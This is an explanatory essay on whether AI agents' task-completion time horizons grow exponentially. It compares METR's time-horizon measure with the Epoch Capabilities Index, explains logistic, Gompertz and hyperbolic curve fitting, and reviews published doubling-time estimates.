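# Is AI agent capability growing exponentially? Fitting growth curves and testing for a plateau

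## The question, the measures and the candidate curves

AI agents are programs in which a language model uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task of many steps. Since 2019 the tasks that the best models can finish have grown from ones that take a skilled person a few seconds to ones that take hours. Most of the public argument about this growth concerns a single chart, first published in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit. It plots the length of task that each leading model can complete against the model's release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances upward represent equal multiples of task length, and a straight line represents exponential growth. The points on the chart lie close to a straight line.

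People disagree about how the trend will continue. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper behind the chart, treated it as exponential, with a doubling time of about seven months. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

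Others see the start of faster growth. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They concluded that development there was running roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that after the assessment appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, said he now expects an intelligence explosion (a runaway loop of AI systems building better AI systems) in 2027. As sceptics have pointed out, outsiders cannot check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

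A third camp sees an S-shaped curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to METR's own data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and argued that a plateau is about as well supported as further exponential growth. Naam objects instead to what the chart measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam grants that such charts may be right about benchmarks but denies that they describe real work. A reporter who visited METR's office wrote in The Indian Express that readers search the chart for signs that a boom is tapering off or accelerating, or for confirmation of what they already believed. The chart can support these different readings because the rival curves nearly coincide in their early stretches.

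### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an AI safety nonprofit funded mainly by private philanthropies, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time, which is always shorter. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, a nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor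 of thirty. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though its name misleads people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), an otherwise critical reanalysis of METR's data, credits the chart with one key idea, which is to measure capability in human time, an external unit.

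The main alternative to the time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has no such anchor. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. A single benchmark stops separating the best models after a few years, once they all score near the top. Few models have taken all the tests, so the index relies on overlaps in which tests they took. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapted a method from educational testing that places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on a common scale. A model gets a higher ECI by doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI describes an ECI value as, on its own, an abstract number. The scale has no natural zero, so doubling an ECI has no particular meaning, whereas doubling a time horizon means tasks twice as long.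 The formulas that follow therefore use the time horizon.

### The candidate curves

The log slope is the most useful quantity for telling the curves apart. It is the growth rate of the horizon h relative to its size, (dh/dt)/h, where t is the date. This equals the slope of ln h over time, which is the steepness seen on METR's chart. While the log slope stays constant at g, the horizon doubles every (ln 2)/g, or about 0.693/g. For example, a log slope of 1.2 per year gives a doubling time of about seven months.

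| Curve | Formula for h | Log slope | Behaviour of the log slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | h₀ + at | a/h | falls from the start |
| Exponential | h₀ · e^(rt) | r | constant |
| Hyperbolic | A/(T − t)^m | m/(T − t) | rises, without limit as t nears T |
| Logistic | K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | r(1 − h/K) | close to r at first, then falls to zero |
| Gompertz | K · e^(−b·e^(−ct)) | c · ln(K/h) | falls from the start, to zero |
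| Logistics added | h₁ + h₂ + … | average of the parts' log slopes, weighted by size | falls and recovers with each wave |
| Logistics multiplied | h₁ × h₂ × … | sum of the parts' log slopes | falls as each part levels off |

Linear growth adds the same number of minutes every month, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every month. The hyperbolic curve is one kind of super-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. In its simplest form, with m = 1, the log slope equals h/A, so the growth rate is proportional to the level already reached, which crudely describes a feedback loop. Rodriguez describes this loop in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement): if AI systems do a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner, does still more of the work, and brings forward the one after it.

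The hyperbola also reaches infinity on a definite date, T, which is less absurd for this measure than it looks. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to do every task that human experts can do, however long, with a success rate of at least 50%, has an infinite 50% horizon by definition. If anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some stage have grown faster than exponentially. As they acknowledge, this is partly a result of how the horizon is defined, and an infinite horizon does not imply unlimited ability. The argument also does not establish when growth would depart from the exponential.

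The logistic curve is the standard S-curve. Its growth at each moment is r·h, as in an exponential, multiplied by 1 − h/K, the fraction of the ceiling K still left to reach. Its log slope is a tenth below its initial value when h reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and half below when h reaches half the ceiling. The Gompertz curve also levels off at a ceiling K, but it has no truly exponential phase because its log slope shrinks by the same percentage in every period from the start. Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, in which ln h is a constant plus b·e^(ct). When b and c are positive, its log slope grows by a fixed percentage per period. When both are negative, the formula gives a Gompertz curve.

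Progress in a technology may also come in successive S-curves. Ge and colleagues model the horizon as a logistic curve for the underlying language model, multiplied by a boost from training models to reason step by step, which follows its own logistic curve. They also prove that a product of k identical logistics with evenly spaced midpoints grows at k times the rate of a single component before the first midpoint. The growth rate then falls by one component's rate each time a component levels off, and after the last midpoint the product can grow by at most another factor of four. They call the middle phase "squared exponential growth", but the growth rate falls during this phase because the logarithm of the product follows a parabola that bends downward.

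Growth from a fixed set of components therefore always levels off eventually. Sustained exponential growth needs new waves to keep arriving, each with a ceiling higher than the last by the same factor if the waves add, or each giving the same proportional boost if they multiply. For example, a tenfold boost every two years averages out to a doubling time of a little over seven months, whatever happens within each wave. Extrapolating the straight line then assumes that breakthroughs will keep coming at regular intervals, which is how Ge and colleagues interpret METR's forecast. They note that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but that nothing guarantees more of them.

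The following numbers are invented. All four curves start at a horizon of one minute, and the exponential doubles at every step.

| Curve | Step 0 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 | Log slope, step 0 | Log slope, step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic (T = 15, m = 9) | 1 | 3.6 | 16.3 | 99 | 953 | 19,683 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Exponential (r = 0.693) | 1 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
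| Gompertz (K = 1,000,000, c = 0.055) | 1 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 49 | 137 | 345 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Logistic (K = 200, r = 0.693) | 1 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 49 | 112 | 167 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

Up to step 4, after four doublings, no two curves differ by more than about a sixth, which would be hard to see given the wide error bars on any single model's horizon. By step 10, the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest. At step 6, the logistic and Gompertz curves are both at 49 minutes, visibly below the exponential, but one has a ceiling of 200 minutes and the other a ceiling of a million. A forecaster can therefore correctly judge that growth has slowed and still know almost nothing about the ceiling.

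### Slowdown, inflection and plateau

"Growth is slowing", "the inflection point has passed" and "growth has stopped" are different claims, but writers often confuse them. A slowdown is a lasting fall in the log slope while the horizon still rises. The inflection point is the moment when absolute gains, in minutes per month, start to fall. A plateau is a lasting period in which the horizon rises by no more than a small amount fixed in advance. The definition needs this threshold because a logistic curve never completely stops rising.

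These events are far apart on the logistic curve in the table. The log slope has fallen by a tenth by about step 4.5, at a horizon of 20 minutes. The inflection comes near step 7.6, at 100 minutes. If a plateau begins when the curve has only 5% further to rise, it begins around step 12.

Growth can slow down without reaching an inflection or a plateau. A horizon that rises by one hour every month slows down forever, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, but it has no inflection and no ceiling. Growth can also change from a fast exponential to a slower one. Kwa and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that training models to act as agents may have given a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025, after which growth would slow. A real plateau can also be temporary if growth comes in successive waves.

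Growth can continue well past the inflection point. A logistic curve reaches its inflection at half its ceiling (K/2), so the horizon can still almost double. If the inflection fell at ten hours, the ceiling would be twenty. A Gompertz curve reaches its inflection earlier, at about 37% of the ceiling, so the horizon can still grow by a factor of about 2.7. Ge and colleagues' fit puts the inflection in the past, and they infer too quickly that it is at least plausible that capabilities "may plateau soon". Elsewhere they describe components that grow exponentially up to the inflection point and plateau after it. But a logistic curve has already lost half its log slope by the inflection, and most of another doubling is still ahead. They also conclude that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear", but these claims should be kept separate because a straight line has no ceiling.

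The claim can still be tested, because a horizon that follows a single logistic can't double again once it has passed the inflection point. One later model with more than twice the horizon at the supposed inflection would refute that curve, though the general S-shaped view could still hold if there were a second wave of growth.

### Two meanings of "logistic"

The word also names something that has nothing to do with growth over time. To find a model's horizon, METR fits a success curve, which gives that one model's probability of success as a function of task length. In the notation of Kwa and colleagues, with s for the length of a task, it amounts to

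p = 1/(1 + (s/h)^β),

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off. For tasks much shorter than h the probability is near 1, at s = h it is one half, and for much longer tasks it approaches zero. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. It levels off at the top because no probability can exceed 1, and that flat top is no evidence of a ceiling on AI progress. The growth curve is the path that h takes from one model to the next. Every model on the chart can have a logistic success curve while the horizons grow exponentially, or hyperbolically, or not at all. As models improve, the success curve simply shifts toward longer tasks.

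METR uses "logistic" in both senses on a single web page. It fits a logistic curve over task length for each agent, and says further down that a logistic curve over calendar time is a poor fit because growth shows no sign of slowing. Epoch AI uses logistic curves in another way, to relate the score on each benchmark to a model's ECI. "Exponential" is also ambiguous. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that a model's chance of success halves with each fixed addition to the length of the task. That would be exponential decay in the success rate as tasks get longer, and it would be compatible with any of the growth curves in the table.

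## Choosing a measure and knowing what its scale does to the curve

The shape of a growth curve depends on the unit of measurement as well as on actual progress. The same series of models can follow a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve, depending on whether the vertical axis shows index points, hours or the percentage of questions answered correctly. Anyone asking whether AI capability grows exponentially therefore has to choose a measure before fitting a curve.

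### Scores that have to flatten

A percentage score must level off because no model can score above 100%. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, is already close to that limit. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The best score therefore rose almost twentyfold in fourteen months, though the comparison is approximate because the two sets differ. The score can now rise by at most 2.4 percentage points, so a plateau from now on would not be evidence that models had stopped getting better at mathematics.

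Steady improvement can produce an S-shaped curve of scores. Suppose that each new model triples the odds of solving a problem, meaning the number of successes per failure. Starting from 5%, the scores run 5, 14, 32, 59, 81, 93 and 97%. The gains grow to 27 points in the middle and shrink to about 5 at the end. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can predict the benchmark scores of models several years away, because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

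A horizon measured in hours has no upper limit, since a task can always be longer. But METR estimates it from a finite set of tasks, and the estimate becomes unreliable once the best models complete nearly all of them.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. Its TH1.1 set has 228, grouped into 79 families of related tasks. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

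METR then needs to know how long each task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, describes how it gets these times. Professionals typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

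Next, each model attempts the same tasks, making around eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The scoring program marks every run as a success or a failure.

From these results METR fits the model's success curve by logistic regression. The equation is the success curve given earlier, rearranged for fitting:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b · log₂ s,

where p is the probability of success and s is the human time in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A larger a means a more able model, and b is the amount by which each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds. The regression finds the values of a and b that best match the observed successes and failures, with less weight on large families so that many similar tasks don't dominate the result.

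At the 50% horizon, the log-odds are zero, so h = 2^(a/b). At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are four to one and the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39, so h = 2^((a − 1.39)/b). Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which imply that a is about 4.13 and b about 0.70. With these values, the model's chance of success is 94% on a four-minute task and 20% on a four-hour one.

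METR estimates each model's horizon from that model's own runs, without using its release date, and then plots the horizons against release dates, so the straight line on the logarithmic chart is a finding. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but say they do not challenge this finding.

The method works only if the time a task takes humans predicts whether a model succeeds at it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found a strong link for software and reasoning tasks, but METR later found only a weak one for tasks about understanding video, so a time horizon for such tasks would mean little.

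METR also treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive because multiplying every human time by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

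An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the line. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the chart would understate the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error.

### Success rates other than 50%

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler success curve in his work on the half-life of AI agents. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and a failure at any step ended the attempt. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one hour would then have a 25% chance of getting through two, and in general

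p = 2^(−s/h).

This model fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. As a rough check, three consecutive stretches, each with an 80% chance of success, have a combined chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate is 15 minutes, a difference Ord considers within the margin of error.

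METR's curve has a second parameter, b, so the ratio can differ between models. The two curves differ most for long tasks. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed about 6% of the time under Ord's curve and 20% under METR's.

Later evidence counted against a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on, and found that the rate fell for every model. An agent that gets through the first hour is therefore less likely to fail in the second. Ord accepted the correction. Hamilton also found that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, though the data were not enough to settle which is right. The choice matters a great deal at high reliability, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve.

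The choice of success rate moves the growth curve up or down without changing its shape, as long as the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons stays the same from model to model. Kwa and colleagues' data fit this pattern, since the two horizons have almost identical doubling times. At Ord's ratio, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about 1.6 doublings, so it reaches any given length nearly a year later if the doubling time is seven months.

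Ord's model also lets us plot the same progress as a falling failure rate. When the 50% horizon goes from one hour to two and then four, the chance of failure per minute drops from about 1.2% to 0.6% and then 0.3%. The curve of failure rates flattens out towards zero, while the curve of horizons in hours keeps getting steeper.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's regression assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relation between log human time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They used one spline for all the models and constrained it so that average difficulty never falls as human time increases.

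They also fitted an item-response model, a method from educational testing that the ECI also uses. It gives each task its own difficulty, which human completion time only partly predicts. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to have the same result. In 83% of model-task pairs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of eight different tasks.

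To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each method on four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. They scored the predictions with proper scoring rules, which give the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probabilities. Both of their methods beat the straight-line version on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

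The reason is that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have only slightly different chances of success at any task length, so the chart exaggerates the gaps between models around GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes. For the strongest models, all three methods give nearly the same success curves.

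They then plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them into minutes. After a simple rescaling, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own revised horizons did. They conclude that METR's method may in effect measure ability across the whole set of tasks, with minutes as little more than a label.

This matters most for tasks longer than 30 hours, the upper end of the set they studied, because difficulty may not keep rising evenly with log human time beyond that point. Newsroom America reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes much longer tasks. If difficulty were flat over part of the new range, steadily improving models would get through that part quickly, and their growth would look super-exponential. If difficulty rose steeply, the same models would appear to stall.

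### Where the exponential comes from

In an online discussion, a METR researcher commenting in a personal capacity explained why the trend is exponential. METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about as many tasks between one and two hours as between two and four, and the share of tasks that models complete has risen at a roughly steady rate. Each equal gain in that share takes the models past another doubling of task length, so the horizon grows exponentially. The trend depends little on the logistic success curve, since it was still exponential when the researcher used a crude straight-line fit instead. Another participant, who estimated success at each length only from tasks of similar length, found a similar trend with wider margins of error.

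Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, estimates that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of raw score. The spacing of the tasks roughly accounts for this figure. Task lengths range from three seconds to 30 hours, or about fifteen doublings, so an even spread would put between 6% and 7% of the tasks in each doubling.

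Lewis argues that the exponential may reflect people more than AI, because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder relative to that person's ability. For instance, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired professionals at tasks from maintaining METR's code, but it would be odd to call them ten times as capable. If difficulty works this way, the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of ability, and AI progress has been roughly linear. Lewis also objects that if hours were units of capability, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to its successor, Opus 4.6, with one of 719, would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

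This is a good argument against using hours to measure intelligence, but a much weaker one against using them to measure task length, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in all the steps before it. Hours are the natural unit for someone who wants to know whether a model could do a two-day job, at least of the kind METR tests. The even spacing of tasks doesn't make exponential growth automatic either, because the horizon would have stalled if the raw scores hadn't kept rising as the remaining tasks got longer.

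### How the ECI converts to hours

The ECI has the opposite appearance. On its scale, recent progress looks close to a straight line. The index uses a formula much like METR's. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the available scores. A benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

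The formula determines how far apart two models are. With k equal to 1, a model that scores 27% on a benchmark is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above it. Lewis objects that other S-shaped formulas would fit the scores equally well but space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own formula, the data would determine little more than the order of the models. The broad trend would probably look similar under most reasonable formulas, as Lewis accepts, but the size of any particular step depends on which one is used.

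Epoch AI sets the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An earlier version had GPT-5 at 2.7. The index has no maximum. Epoch AI regards it as linear, meaning that a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but warns that other quantities may not change linearly with ECI scores.

The time horizon is one of these. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A gain of x points therefore multiplies the horizon by 2^(x/5), and a straight line on the ECI becomes an exponential in hours. This is partly because the logarithm of the horizon has the same role in METR's success curve as C has in the ECI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers a period in which the best score rose by about 15 points a year. At 5 points per doubling,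 that is about three doublings a year, or one every four months. The conversion also works for the 80% horizon if its ratio to the 50% horizon stays constant.

The invented series of models below improves at exactly this pace. The last column gives their scores on a benchmark of only one-hour tasks, assuming a success curve about as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

| Month | 50% horizon | Index, at 5 points per doubling | Score on one-hour tasks |
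|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 minutes | 100 | 6% |
| 8 | 15 minutes | 110 | 20% |
| 16 | 1 hour | 120 | 50% |
| 24 | 4 hours | 130 | 80% |
| 32 | 16 hours | 140 | 94% |
| 40 | 64 hours | 150 | 98% |

The horizon grows exponentially, the index rises in a straight line, and the score follows an S-curve. The S-curve's inflection point comes at month 16 because that is when the horizon reaches the length of the tasks in the benchmark, not because the models' progress changed.

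The 5-point rule is approximate, and Epoch AI's own figures suggest that it has not always held. Epoch AI estimates that growth sped up in 2024 by 90% on the ECI but by only 40% on METR's time horizon. With a fixed conversion, the two percentages would match. If both estimates are right, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about a third more ECI points after the speedup than before, although noise could explain some of the gap. At 6 points per doubling, 15 points a year would mean a doubling time of nearly five months.

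### Which statements survive a change of scale

Some statements about progress are true on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. If a new model beats the previous record in hours, it also beats it in log hours. If one company's models reach a given level eight months after another's, the gap is eight months on all of these scales. A complete halt in progress is a flat line on all of them too. But a flat line may also hide real progress if the scale doesn't separate models that differ, as happens with percentage scores near 100%.

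Whether growth appears to be approaching a ceiling depends on the scale. In the table, the horizon doubles without limit while the score approaches 100%. The date of the inflection point and whether absolute gains are shrinking also depend on the scale.

Exponential growth stays exponential under some changes of scale. Multiplying every horizon by a constant, as in converting minutes to hours, also preserves the doubling time. Raising every horizon to a fixed power changes the doubling time. Squaring the horizons, for example, halves it. Super-exponential growth bends upward even on a logarithmic chart, so that chart is useful for detecting it.

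A sudden change in growth rate depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual one, which can disappear entirely on a different scale. If growth abruptly becomes 50% faster, it does so on any smooth scale, because changing the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. However, a sharp kink in the scale itself can create a false break, for example where the scale switches from one set of tasks to another, or at the edges of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

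Any threshold for a plateau therefore needs a unit. If 5 ECI points equal one doubling of the horizon, a 5% rise in the horizon is only about a third of a point. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a width of 6.9 points, or more than one doubling. The ECI therefore could not distinguish a horizon that had stopped growing from one that was still growing slowly.

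Measuring a different quantity can change the curve more than any change of scale. OpenAI recently proposed tracking log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over about the same period, the 50% horizon rose about seventyfold, from roughly 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Perplexity leaves out what models learn after pretraining, and thezvi attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years to this later training. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a measurement artefact, but even if the graph is accurate, agents kept improving while pretraining plateaued.

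## Fitting an exponential and reading its doubling time

METR's published doubling times for its own tasks range from 89 to 207 days. All come from the same procedure, applied to overlapping sets of models. Much of the difference depends on which years and tasks the fit includes.

### The procedure

Kwa and colleagues tested 16 models, 12 of which were frontier models when they were released, on 170 tasks. Of these tasks, 97 took between one minute and 30 hours and were mostly about software, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. The other 66 were single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The researchers wrote these short tasks because models released before GPT-4 failed almost all the longer ones.

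To fit the growth curve, they took the 12 frontier models and regressed the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon on the date its developer announced it:

log₂ h = u + v·t,

where t is the date in days. The regression chooses u and v so that the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. Because the logarithm is to base 2, v is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is 1/v. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. That is about 1.8 doublings a year, which makes the horizon 3.4 times as long each year.

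The margin of error comes from a bootstrap, a method that imitates collecting the data again. A computer draws task families at random from the original list, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks from those families and runs from those tasks. It estimates every model's horizon from this new sample, fits a new line and records the doubling time. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the doubling times lay between 166 and 240 days.

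This interval is narrower than the error bars on individual models would suggest, because unusually easy tasks lengthen every model's horizon and barely change the slope of the fitted line. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

Every round uses the same 12 models, so the interval does not show how much the doubling time depends on which models are included. Kwa and colleagues resampled the models only in a separate analysis of when the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours). Every round also fits a straight line, so the interval does not account for the possibility that growth isn't exponential.

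For long forecasts, an error in the doubling time matters far more than an error in the horizons. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of one month. At 218 days per doubling, reaching a one-month horizon takes 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a true doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

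### What a good fit can establish

Kwa and colleagues also tried a linear and a hyperbolic curve, and both fitted poorly. A straight line from GPT-2's two-second horizon in February 2019 to o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would give GPT-4 a horizon of over an hour in March 2023, but METR's estimate at the time was about five minutes.

The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. However, R² is a weak test here because the horizons grew more than three-thousandfold, or nearly twelve doublings, from GPT-2 to o3. Almost any steadily rising line accounts for most of that variation, and a line with an R² of 0.96 can still typically be off by a factor of about 1.6.

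A high R² does not establish that growth is exponential, as the invented curves in the earlier table show. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the six logistic values gives an R² of 0.97, even though the growth rate has fallen by more than four fifths by the last step. The hyperbola also gives 0.97, although its growth rate has tripled, and the Gompertz curve gives 0.99. From these figures alone, a reader would take all three for exponentials. To detect a bend, one has to check which points lie above the line and which lie below it. If growth is slowing, the points at both ends tend to lie below the line and those in the middle above it, and the pattern is reversed if growth is speeding up.

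The hyperbola in that table also shows that faster-than-exponential growth remains possible, even though the hyperbolic curve Kwa and colleagues tried fit poorly. They did not fit more flexible curves, such as a logistic or a double exponential, because 12 models are too few to estimate the extra parameters. A logistic with a high enough ceiling would fit as well as the exponential does, so METR's objection that growth has shown no sign of slowing does not rule one out. METR's stronger objection is that small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

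The exponential has predicted models left out of the fit reasonably well, which is a harder test. Kwa and colleagues' first data set began with GPT-4 in 2023. They then wrote the very short tasks, measured GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and found that extending the later trend backwards matched these models within the margin of error. The match was loose. The later trend had a doubling time of 172 days and the full series 207, so two lines with those slopes that meet at GPT-4's release differ by almost a factor of three at GPT-2's. After publication, METR measured new models throughout 2025 and found growth consistent with the historical rate. These results are better evidence than R² that growth had not slowed by then, but they cannot exclude a gradual acceleration.

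### The published doubling times

METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January 2026 when it moved from its original task set, TH1, to TH1.1. The table gives the doubling times under both sets, with 95% intervals where METR published them. The last column converts the TH1.1 figures into growth per year.

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
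| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time shortens with each later starting date. The three periods overlap, so every model released since 2024 is also in the two longer series. If growth did speed up, the 196-day figure averages slower early growth and faster recent growth. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 lay above their trend line, but with only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, they could not tell whether the faster recent growth was noise.

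The long series also depends heavily on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, its only models from before 2023, which cover the first four of its nearly seven years. METR did not run these models on TH1.1 and reused their TH1 horizons, which helps explain why the doubling time since 2019 did not change.

For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time is a fifth shorter with the new tasks. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which makes the fitted line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two columns measure slightly different things. The new figure of 131 days lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211, but this is weak evidence that the two estimates agree. The interval shows how much the result would vary with an entirely new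 set of tasks, and most of the TH1.1 tasks were already in TH1.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the regression that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, but it flattens the fitted line because it affects the latest models. The January doubling times predate the correction.

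Forecasts based on these doubling times soon diverge widely. If we start in November 2025 with the January estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 196 days implies a horizon of about 22 hours at the end of 2026, compared with 45 hours for 131 days and 124 hours for 89 days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026 by taking the long-run trend and allowing for some acceleration. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

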